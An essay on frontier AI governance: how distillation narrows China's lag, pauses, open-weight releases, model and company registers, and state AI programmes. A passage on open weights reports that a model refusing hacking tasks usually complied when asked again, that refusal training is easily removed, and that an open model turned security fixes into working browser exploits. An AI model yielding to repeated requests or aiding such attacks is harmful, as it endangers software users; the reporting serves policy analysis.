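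Copying a method is faster than inventing it, because the follower already knows that it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A follower that understood a new method immediately would still need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leaders would keep making progress during that time.

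Training on the leaders' output seems to help followers most. Leading American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5 per cent in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. In this training, a leader's model may try a problem thousands of times before it finds a good solution, which a follower's model can then learn from. In one study, training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

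Smaller models gain less from distillation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a competition mathematics test, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Distilled models may also do well on the subjects tested but badly on others. A writer for Epoch AI guessed that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in compute several times smaller but does not eliminate it, and called the evidence patchy.

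It is harder to establish how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation in practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. But much of it produces small, cheap models for particular tasks. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as routine cleaning and refining of data, and says the campaigns that Anthropic first exposed had a very mixed impact.

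Some Chinese developers dislike depending on other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling them. He reportedly said that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would rarely let ByteDance take the lead. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

### Thirteen months without the leaders

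ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American developers and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans.

The estimate of the current lag is based largely on Epoch AI's average of seven months. It also draws on work by the Institute for Progress, which estimated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute then used distillation experiments, including DeepSeek's, to estimate that copying reduces that lead by 6.5 months.

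This roughly means that each doubling of the compute advantage corresponds to a fixed amount of time. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each corresponds to 3.25 months, and distillation has the same effect as two doublings.

ChinaTalk thinks the true benefit of following is somewhat larger, because followers gain from more than distillation. They can also buy training exercises and data sets a few months late at a much lower price, and read about or steal methods that have already worked. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another.

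Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. This second estimate supports the proportion more than the totals, since almost doubling the paper's gap of three to six months gives at most about six to 12 months.

The compute figure is a weak point. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 per cent. At 3.25 months per doubling, that ratio of about five to one would produce a lead of only 7.8 months, leaving less than one month of difference from Epoch AI's average for following to explain. The Federal Reserve compared whole countries, while the Institute for Progress compared leading laboratories. The laboratories are the better comparison here, but the estimated effect of following depends heavily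 on that choice.

ChinaTalk's headline figures also seem to leave out the two months it added for unreleased models. Adding those months would put Chinese developers eight or nine months behind now, and 15 or 16 months behind without the benefits of following. The estimate assumes that Chinese developers would change nothing else if they lost those benefits, but they would more likely do more research of their own, as ByteDance has begun to do.

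Several people who stress China's dependence also have a policy to defend. ChinaTalk concludes that America could slow down safely, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes a similar case. Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls, attributes how close Chinese models are to talent, loopholes in those controls and large-scale distillation. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, however, said that with a lead of "six to nine months" every month counted.

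The next year should provide a better test of how much distillation helps followers catch up. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts and other laboratories manage the same, the lag should grow noticeably. If Chinese models are still six months behind at the end of 2027, distillation probably mattered less than these estimates suggest. The new chip rules could also lengthen the lag, which will make the result harder to interpret.

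### If the leaders slow down

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. In the first, American laboratories accept limits on their computing power or on the use of AI to automate research. If they gave up half of their compute, they would lose one doubling of four, and the lead without following would eventually fall from 13 months to 9.75. If followers kept winning back half of that lead, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to 4.9. Halving compute would therefore shorten the lead by only about a quarter.

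A complete stop is riskier because followers could keep learning from models already public and might catch up in about seven months. After that, they would probably slow down, with nobody to follow and about a sixteenth of the leaders' computing power. The earlier example, in which four laboratories pause for a year, assumed that the outsider continues at the same speed. If ChinaTalk is right, that overstates the danger, though the outsider would still have caught up before the year ended.

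In the second scenario, laboratories keep building but hold each new model back for longer. For example, an American laboratory might finish a model in January and release it in March, and a Chinese follower might match it in October. If the laboratory instead waited until September to release the model, a follower that never needed it would still match it in October, but one that depended on it entirely would take until the following April, seven months after its release.

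The laboratory's true lead, counted from January, would therefore be between nine and 15 months instead of nine. But its customers would see a lead of only one to seven months over the follower's product. Delays may protect a laboratory's lead in capability while shrinking its commercial lead.

### Applying the 12-month rule

Under the Frontier Model Forum's 12-month rule, a follower that releases a model in July 2027 has to beat the best model widely deployed by July 2026. A follower seven months behind should pass, because its model matches the best of December 2026. The same is true of a follower four to nine months behind. A follower 13 months behind fails, because its model matches the best of June 2026, which is already part of the standard.

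By these figures, the leading Chinese developers could meet the Forum's definition now but might not if they had to work alone. This is not a firm prediction, because the difference between 12 months and 13 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the estimates. Still, the leaders could push followers outside the Forum's definition of the frontier by defending their models well. Those followers would keep building models about a year behind the leaders' in capability, with less reason to take part in the Forum's safety work.

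The follower's July model would also age out of the test around December 2027, when the models it matched had been out for a year. If the follower released a flagship every six months, it would fail the test for only about a month before the next release. Moonshot expected its next gap between flagships to stretch to 12 months or more if it lost its overseas chips, and a 12-month gap would leave the same follower failing the test for about seven months. The Forum would have to decide whether a member should lose and regain its status in this way.

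Delayed releases make it easier to qualify, because the 12 months begin only when a model is widely deployed. If the leaders held back every new model for another six months, a follower could be six months further behind the true frontier and still qualify.

### A release that nobody can recall

A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. If it later discovers that the model can help someone attack a power company, it can publish a safer version, but people can keep using and sharing the old one.

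A company that runs a closed model can monitor how people use it, block dangerous requests with a second program, close accounts, and repair a safeguard when someone bypasses it. AISI points out that all of these measures require control over access. The main safeguard that remains when the weights are released is refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, and people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI didn't need to reverse it to test DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, because the model refused only occasionally and usually complied when asked again a few times.

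AISI therefore treats the lag as preparation time for defenders. Those who can use the best closed models have four to seven months to find and fix flaws before a similar model is available to everyone without the same safeguards. Epoch AI showed in October that attackers could use an open model, GLM-5.3, to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser before users received the fixes. The model turned public security fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

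Publishing a model's weights also lets people outside the developer's own staff change the model. Any company, university or criminal group with suitable hardware can do so without having to tell the developer.

The developers that publish these models often fall below the legal thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, so even Europe's presumption doesn't cover them. Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher on the Capabilities Index than xAI's Grok 4, which may have used 86 times as much compute. However, the compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the model was inefficient for its size.

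### Who develops a modified model?

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model, for example by downloading it and training it further, becomes the provider of a new model under the AI Act if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is 10^25 operations, so a third is about 3.3 × 10^24.

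For DeepSeek V4-Pro, a third of the original training compute would be about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, which would take 1,000 H100 chips three months and cost around $2.3 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. Most modifications are far smaller. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion word fragments are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into another model. If that model was originally trained on 10 trillion fragments, the modification uses 0.04 per cent of its original compute, less than one eight-hundredth of what the criterion requires.

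So the criterion leaves out most hobbyists and small businesses, which is presumably what the Commission wanted. It also leaves out a person who strips the safeguards from a powerful model, because that takes very little compute. The original developer keeps its duties for the original model but may never hear of the change.

Small modifications can add up. Suppose four companies in turn each download the latest version of a model and add 20 per cent to its total training compute. The final version has about twice the training compute of the first. If each company measures its addition against the version it downloaded, all of them stay below the one-third threshold, and nobody becomes the provider of the final version.

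A lower fraction would catch more of these cases, but it would also catch thousands of companies that adapt a model to answer questions about insurance. A criterion based on what a modification does, such as removing safeguards or adding a dangerous skill, would fit the risk better. However, a regulator would then have to test modified models it may not know exist.

### The hardware and skill that remain

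Having the weights doesn't make someone a frontier developer. Z.AI's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, which take up 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so holding the weights alone requires ten H100s. In practice, an operator would use two servers with eight chips each, which is about $480,000 of chips at $30,000 apiece.

Models that fit on a personal machine are much weaker than the best open-weight and closed models. Tom's Hardware reports that on Artificial Analysis's index in late November, the best closed model scored 65, the best open-weight model scored 47, and two models that people can often run locally scored 20. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less before.

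People who can't afford the hardware can rent it and run an open model cheaply. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hosting company could, however, refuse to serve a customer it caught attacking a network.

Improving a large model is harder than running it. Strong reasoning usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model practises many kinds of task and a program checks the results. A newcomer has to build those tasks, keep thousands of chips working together and find out by experiment which methods work. Even MiniMax and Z.AI, two Chinese developers that are good at following the leaders, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI.

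An open release therefore enables many people to remove a safeguard or teach a model a narrow skill, but far fewer to improve it across the board. A threshold on compute or spending has some chance of identifying those who can make broad improvements. The companies that host models and rent out chips are best placed to notice the others.

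## Can a new developer be seen before it arrives?

An AI developer does most of its work before it has anything to show, so outsiders who want to spot it early have to look for indirect signs, such as the people it hires, the chips it buys, the electricity it uses and the smaller models it publishes. xAI, DeepSeek and Xiaomi all left such signs.

### xAI

Elon Musk and Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, incorporated X.AI in Nevada in March 2023, according to *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023). That month Musk signed a public letter asking developers to pause training powerful models, so his public statements were a poor guide to his plans.

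The first report of Musk's chips was wrong about their purpose. Silicon Republic's *Musk could take on OpenAI with generative AI investment* (2023) reported in April that he had bought 10,000 graphics processors, apparently for Twitter, which he owned. The Financial Times reported the same month that he was seeking investors for a separate AI start-up.

| Months before Grok-3 | Sign | Who could see it |
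|---|---|---|
| 23 | Nevada company filing | Anyone who searched the state's records |
| 22 | Thousands of Nvidia chips | Reporters with inside sources |
| 19 | Launch with 12 named team members, most of them formerly at Google or DeepMind | Everyone |
| 9 | $6 billion from investors, and a press report of a planned supercomputer | Investors and the business press |
| 8 | Announcement of the Memphis site | Everyone, but the mayor and utilities knew earlier |
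| 7 | Musk's forecast that Grok-3 should be the world's most powerful AI | Listeners to a podcast |
| 5 | 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running in Memphis | Everyone |
| 2 | 200,000 chips | Everyone |

By September 2024 an outsider could have worked out that xAI was about to cross the American compute threshold of 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, its 100,000 H100s would perform that many in about 29 days. *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that the previous model, Grok-2, used only about 15,000 H100s, which would have needed more than six months to do the same. Grok-3, released in February 2025, crossed the threshold.

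The speed of construction was harder to foresee. Daily Memphian's *The xAI gigafactory could be ready this summer or fall* (2024) reported that in May The Information had expected the supercomputer by August 2025. The Daily Memphian's own source thought it could be ready eight to 12 months sooner. xAI switched it on at the start of September 2024. Musk said the work took 122 days, which would put its start in early May, about a month before the public announcement.

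### DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares. The fund had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before American export controls began in October 2022. In 2023 it announced that it would pursue general AI, and set up DeepSeek as a separate company.

DeepSeek then published its work quite openly. It released a coding model in November 2023 and a large general model, V2, in May 2024. V2 was so cheap to use that Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies cut their own prices, so competitors had noticed DeepSeek eight months before most of the public did. The newsletter ChinaTalk published a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in November 2024. The company released a preview of its reasoning model that month and V3 in December.

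DeepSeek released its full reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. A week later its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

A compute threshold would have given no warning. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each word fragment and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the European threshold and about 3 per cent of the American one.

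### Xiaomi

Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, was already well known in China when it began to build large language models. In December 2024 the Chinese press reported that it was assembling a cluster of 10,000 graphics processors and trying to hire Luo Fuli, a researcher who had worked on DeepSeek's models. Luo confirmed in November 2025 that she had joined Xiaomi.

Xiaomi published a small model, MiMo-7B, in April 2025 and a much larger one, MiMo-V2-Flash, that December. In September 2026 it claimed the highest score of any open-weight model. Anyone who followed Chinese technology news could have known 21 months earlier that Xiaomi was investing heavily, but not that it would do so well.

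Xiaomi's size made its AI effort easy to overlook. The company can use AI chips for its phones, cars and factories, so a large chip order doesn't necessarily mean it is training a frontier model. MiMo-V2-Flash also took only about 2.4 × 10^24 operations to train, fewer than DeepSeek-V3.

### A start-up that releases nothing

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. They said they would sell nothing until they had built an AI far more capable than people. The company had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, and Google agreed to supply it with computing power. By the end of 2025 it had released no product.

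The company has presumably trained models on those chips, but outsiders don't know how large or how good the models are. They can at least estimate how much training it could afford. At Heim and Koessler's rather low price of $70 million for a run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations, $1 billion would pay for 14 runs.

### Unknown companies and unexpected progress

An entrant can surprise people because they had never heard of it, or because they knew of it but underestimated its progress. A list of companies helps prevent only the first kind of surprise.

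Most Americans had not heard of DeepSeek in January 2025, but specialists and its Chinese competitors already knew of it. Specialists were surprised by how well R1 performed and how little computing power V3 had used. Similarly, everyone in the industry knew Xiaomi, but few expected it to claim first place. xAI surprised people with how fast it built the Memphis site.

So none of the three was unknown to people who followed the industry closely. That is somewhat reassuring, but all three eventually released something. Epoch AI's counts of large models likewise include only those that developers have announced. A company that trained a powerful model in secret and never released it wouldn't appear among these examples or in Epoch's counts.

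Safe Superintelligence's founders, investors and chip supplier are public, but its progress isn't. A government would need information from inside the company to learn about its progress.

### A register of models

In July 2023, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly) suggested that developers register their largest models with the government to provide such information. *AI Model Registries* (2024) developed the idea into a central national database of frontier models.

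Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares this with the registration of cars, pesticides and securities. Developers would disclose a model's training compute, parameter count, training data, any safety test results, and what they knew about its capabilities and risks. The information would stay confidential. They wouldn't have to pass a test to register, but would face penalties for leaving things out or lying.

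Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before buying access to it, much as employers check that a new hire may legally work. This would spread enforcement across thousands of buyers and give foreign developers a reason to register. If the government discovered a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and law-abiding customers would have to stop using the model.

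The duty to register would begin when a developer wanted to deploy a model in the country, so a company that trained models but never released them wouldn't have to register. Hadfield and her co-authors suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, the largest model available in 2023. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, about six times as many as DeepSeek-V3, so V3 would have fallen below the threshold. Hadfield accepts that small models may later need regulation and argues that a register would give officials the knowledge to decide.

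She also leaves open whether businesses should check the registration of an open-weight model they download for internal use. If they don't have to, the model could spread through thousands of companies without its developer registering anywhere.

### New York's list of companies

New York has chosen to register companies. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state after 1 January 2027 without a current disclosure statement. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed one.

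Under the statute, a company files its names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The statute doesn't mention models, training compute or plans, although the state office that runs the register can ask for more. A basic filing would therefore show that a company exists, but not that it is about to make a large advance.

Other duties in the law fill part of this gap. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), large developers must send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Officials could learn about a powerful unreleased model this way, but only from a company that already counts as large.

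A company that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. The penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model", a term that the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) doesn't define. A court would probably take it to mean a large developer's frontier model.

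New York's registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. A spokeswoman gave no details of how the state would pursue companies that don't register, according to Infobae. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. The Attorney General has since announced a separate AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

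### Notice before a training run

A register of planned training runs would give earlier warning than a register of finished models. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report plans to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to report computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. The Memphis site was almost exactly at the cluster threshold when it opened with 100,000 H100s, and well above it when the number doubled.

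President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok-3.

California and New York count a company as a frontier developer once it starts a large enough training run, but neither requires it to announce the run. The company's first regular public document is the report it publishes when it deploys the model. The EU requires advance notice once a provider knows its model will pass 10^25 operations, but that rule would not have covered V3 or MiMo-V2-Flash.

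### Following the chips and the electricity

The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) recommended that the US government track data centres able to train frontier models and require their operators to check customers who use large amounts of computing power. Chip suppliers could also report large orders, and officials would learn of a new effort months before training began.

The name on an order can be misleading, though. xAI got started faster, according to Hetzner, by taking chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla. Sales records would have shown a car company as the buyer. High-Flyer's purchases would have looked like a hedge fund buying computers for trading. Sales records also miss a company that rents its chips, unless the chips' owner has to report its customers.

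A small order is even easier to miss. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. An order of that size would exceed the American limit on overseas rentals, which is about 750 H100s. But if every sale above that level had to be reported, officials would also have to sort through reports from many companies with no interest in frontier AI.

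Large data centres are difficult to hide. xAI's Memphis site needed 150 megawatts, and Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024) describes at least 18 gas-burning generators that gave off a steady haze. Satellite images can show construction, cooling equipment and generators. Epoch AI combines such images with permits to estimate the capacity of large sites.

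Power records alone would have understated the size of xAI's Memphis site. The local utility had approved only 50 megawatts, and xAI needed the Tennessee Valley Authority's permission for the other 100. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, 50 megawatts would run about 36,000 H100s, little more than a third of those on site. The generators supplied much of the remaining power.

Utility officials who knew the full request couldn't easily share it because they had signed confidentiality agreements. City council members learned of the project the night before or the day of the announcement. The utility published the expected demand after residents complained. It refused a reporter's request for its contracts with xAI because the reporter wasn't a citizen of Tennessee.

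The same estimate puts DeepSeek's 2,048 chips at about 3 megawatts, which would hardly stand out in an ordinary data centre. A company that rents space in Google's or Amazon's buildings is equally hard to spot from above, however much computing power it uses.

The table shows what each measure would have revealed about the four developers if it had applied to all of them, including the two Chinese companies.

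| Measure | xAI before Grok-3 | DeepSeek before R1 | Xiaomi in 2025 | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model register, threshold just above GPT-4 | Yes, at release | No | No | No, nothing deployed |
| New York's list of large developers | Yes, if X's revenue counted | No | No | No, without revenue |
| Reports of planned runs above 10^26 | Yes, before training | No | No | Only if it planned one |
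| Chip-sale records | Partly, under Tesla's name | Yes, as a hedge fund | Probably, with its purpose unclear | Not if it rents |
| Power and satellite data | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Not in a shared data centre |

### Waiting for last year's revenue

New York's register leaves out a frontier developer until it and its affiliates have earned more than $500 million in a full calendar year.

Suppose a new company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and starts selling access to it on 1 January 2027. It earns $10 million in January, and its monthly revenue then grows by $5 million every month. It earns $450 million in 2027, so it isn't a large developer in 2028. During 2028 it earns $1.17 billion, but it becomes a large developer only on 1 January 2029.

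For two years the company doesn't have to register or publish a safety framework. In that time, the largest training run would grow about 21-fold on Epoch AI's trend. A test based on revenue over the previous 12 months would cover the company from the end of January 2028, when that revenue reaches $510 million. That is 11 months earlier, but still more than a year after its model goes on sale.

This delay doesn't apply to a company whose affiliates already have enough revenue, because New York counts the revenue of all companies under common control. Musk controlled both xAI and X (formerly Twitter), so xAI would probably have been a large developer as soon as it began training Grok-3. Xiaomi's phone sales would also put it over the revenue threshold, but it would still need a model above the compute threshold.

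The rule therefore gives independent start-ups the longest delay, and a start-up that sells nothing can wait indefinitely. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause avoids this by counting a company's planned spending for the current year.

### Duties that apply automatically

If a law applies to every developer that crosses a threshold, officials may not need to predict who will cross it. A company can calculate its training compute and tell whether the law covers it, just as a growing shop can tell when it must register for sales tax. By that reasoning, officials would do better to check whether companies comply than to watch chip orders and power stations.

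This argument works well for a company like xAI, which is based in the United States, sells to Americans and has too much at stake to ignore the law completely. If California's law had been in force in February 2025, xAI would have had to publish a report with Grok-3 whether or not anyone in the state government had expected the model.

Automatic duties still need someone to enforce them. In Memphis, xAI ran its generators without air permits. The county health department said it regulated only generators that stayed in one place for more than 364 days, and that xAI's were the Environmental Protection Agency's responsibility. After reporters and residents inquired, the agency said it was looking into the matter. It was debatable whether xAI had broken a rule, but it kept running the generators while officials worked out who was responsible for checking.

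The argument also depends on the law requiring something useful at the right time. A start-up with little revenue could cross New York's compute threshold, train for two more years and comply fully without publishing anything, as long as it didn't deploy a model.

Automatic duties would have done very little in DeepSeek's case. Its model was below the thresholds, the company was in China, and nobody could recall the weights once it had published them. Earlier notice would at least have given hospitals and software makers time to prepare for a dangerous open model.

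Developers that want to slow down together need advance warning for a different reason. Before four laboratories agree to a six-month pause, they need to know whether anyone outside the agreement is less than six months behind. A report published with the outsider's new model comes too late to inform that decision.

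## Can state programmes be excluded or bound?

A developer that stays outside a pause and keeps training might be a government. Governments can train models in their own laboratories, pay others to train them, or steer private companies, and no foreign regulator has authority over a government.

### Four kinds of state involvement

Abu Dhabi's government has its own laboratory, the Technology Innovation Institute, which publishes the Falcon models. The largest, released in 2023, had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion word fragments. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the number used for GPT-4, which was released the same year. The institute then concentrated on much smaller models. The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and in November 2025 President Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission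 required it to link their supercomputers and data in one AI system. The system is for scientific research, so it isn't an obvious rival to OpenAI's models.

Other governments pay for a national model that someone else builds. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train. South Korea's science ministry runs a contest. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by companies such as LG, SK Telecom and Naver, to build a model at least 95 per cent as good as the world's best. It dropped Naver's team in January 2026 because the team's model reused part of Alibaba's Qwen. Apertus was well behind the leading models when it was released, and a model could meet the Korean target while still trailing the best.

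China's strongest developers are companies that the state steers. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes how the central government controls where data centres go and is building a national network that lets companies use spare computing power. The government's policy documents promote open-weight models, but private companies design the models. Beijing has also blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI company. It is hard to tell how much the state directs any one laboratory, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Saudi Arabia relies more on ownership. The state owns most of Aramco, and its sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, in 2025.

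Armed forces can buy frontier models instead of building them. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In September 2026 it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, in *Bessent*). A secret project to train a frontier model would leave little public evidence, so the lack of a known example is weak evidence that none exists.

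| State involvement | Example | Who trains the model | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Employees of the state | Far behind |
| Funded national model | Apertus in Switzerland, the contest in South Korea | Public universities or companies | Behind |
| Company under state direction | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China | Companies | Roughly four to seven months behind |
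| Military or intelligence project | Pentagon contracts with American laboratories | Companies | At the frontier, using bought models |

In the known cases at or near the frontier, companies train the models. A rule that binds those companies would therefore affect their governments too, at least until a government decided to train a model itself.

Some governments could do that sooner than the table suggests. Switzerland, a country of nine million people, already owns a supercomputer, Alps, with about 10,750 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, these chips would reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in about nine months if the Swiss used the machine for nothing else. The country would also need engineers who know how to run training on that scale.

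### How the laws treat governments

The EU AI Act treats a public authority as a provider if it places a general-purpose model on the market, so a government laboratory that publishes a model in Europe has duties under the Act, as a company would. But Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Under the EU's treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

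The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion, so the Act still applies to a system that a company sells to both an army and a hospital. But it doesn't apply to a model that a defence ministry trains for its own use and never offers to anyone else, however powerful the model is.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. California's law, in the copy on the legal site Counsel Stack, has the same exclusion, and so does an Illinois bill, *HB4705*. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone make or release a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human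 oversight, or escaped control.

Suppose a company supplies a model to the Pentagon, which uses it in a lawful cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage. The company is still a frontier developer, but its safety framework doesn't have to cover the risk of that attack, only the risk of a criminal using the model for the same purpose. The bill is less clear about a model that escapes control while a federal agency is using it lawfully, because the agency's activity and the model's escape both contribute to the harm.

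The revenue tests leave out most public laboratories, as they do start-ups with no sales. Even if the FRONTIER Act applies to public laboratories, one could train a frontier model and spend $3 billion of public money on AI in three years, yet stay in the bill's lowest tier. But private contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, and a court might count the government's payments to them as revenue.

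American states generally can't regulate the federal government, so California would have little power over a federal laboratory even without the exclusion. Congress could set limits. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but neither has passed.

Foreign governments are harder for Congress to bind. The exclusion for lawful federal activity doesn't cover them, but since 1976 American law has protected foreign states from most lawsuits, with an exception for commercial activity. A state-owned company that sold access to a model in the United States could probably be sued in an American court, but a foreign army that trained a model for its own use could not.

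### What companies can withhold

A group of companies can refuse to admit a government but can't stop it from training a model. States can raise taxes, build power stations and run a programme at a loss for years. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the Swiss federal government's annual spending.

Governments also have power over the companies. The Defense Production Act lets the US president require a firm to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. A 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to support the state's intelligence work. If a self-governing group of companies expelled its own government, that government could still order the members to help.

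Companies have more to withhold from a foreign state. They can refuse it access to their best models, warnings about new weaknesses and the help of their engineers. This matters most to a state that is behind and hopes to catch up through distillation. Advanced chips matter more than any of these, but governments decide where suppliers may export them.

### How the nuclear treaty drew its line

Nuclear weapons offer the nearest precedent for limiting which states may have a technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, recognises as weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they were promised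 access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five weapon states agreed to pursue disarmament.

This gives the treaty a boundary as clear as any that Ostrom found, and no state can become a recognised weapon state by building a better bomb. But the clear definition didn't bind every state. India and Pakistan never joined, and both have tested nuclear weapons. Israel never joined either, and most experts believe it has nuclear weapons, though it has not confirmed this. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

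Four of the nine states with nuclear weapons are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, so the treaty may have prevented a good deal of proliferation. Alliances and the cost of the weapons probably helped too.

Exporting countries began to control nuclear inputs after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and sets common conditions for selling nuclear materials and equipment. In 2008, after American lobbying, the group agreed to let its members trade with India even though India had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Suppliers can maintain a restriction for decades and then exempt a country they want as a partner.

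### Where the comparison fails

A date would be a strange way to choose the recognised AI states, because the list would depend on which training threshold the negotiators chose. Suppose a treaty recognised any country whose developers had trained a model above a set threshold by the end of 2026. At 10^25 operations, Mistral's models would qualify France and Aramco's would qualify Saudi Arabia, while DeepSeek V4-Pro would just miss. At 10^26, both countries would drop out on the figures available. The 1967 cutoff for recognised nuclear states didn't have this problem, because a nuclear explosion had either happened by then or it hadn't.

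A secret training run would also be much harder to detect than a bomb test. Seismographs around the world picked up all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. A training run produces no such signal, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Belfield is more optimistic, and compares a 960-megawatt data centre with the nuclear plant beside it because satellites can easily see both. The comparison holds for the largest sites, but a government could easily power a cluster as small as DeepSeek's on a military base.

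Ease of copying is probably the most serious difference between frontier AI and nuclear weapons. In the 1970s A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch contractor, took designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Pakistan still needed about a decade to build the plants and produce enough material for a bomb. A government that stole a frontier model's weights could use the finished model as soon as it had the hardware to run it.

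Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The higher levels are for defending against states.

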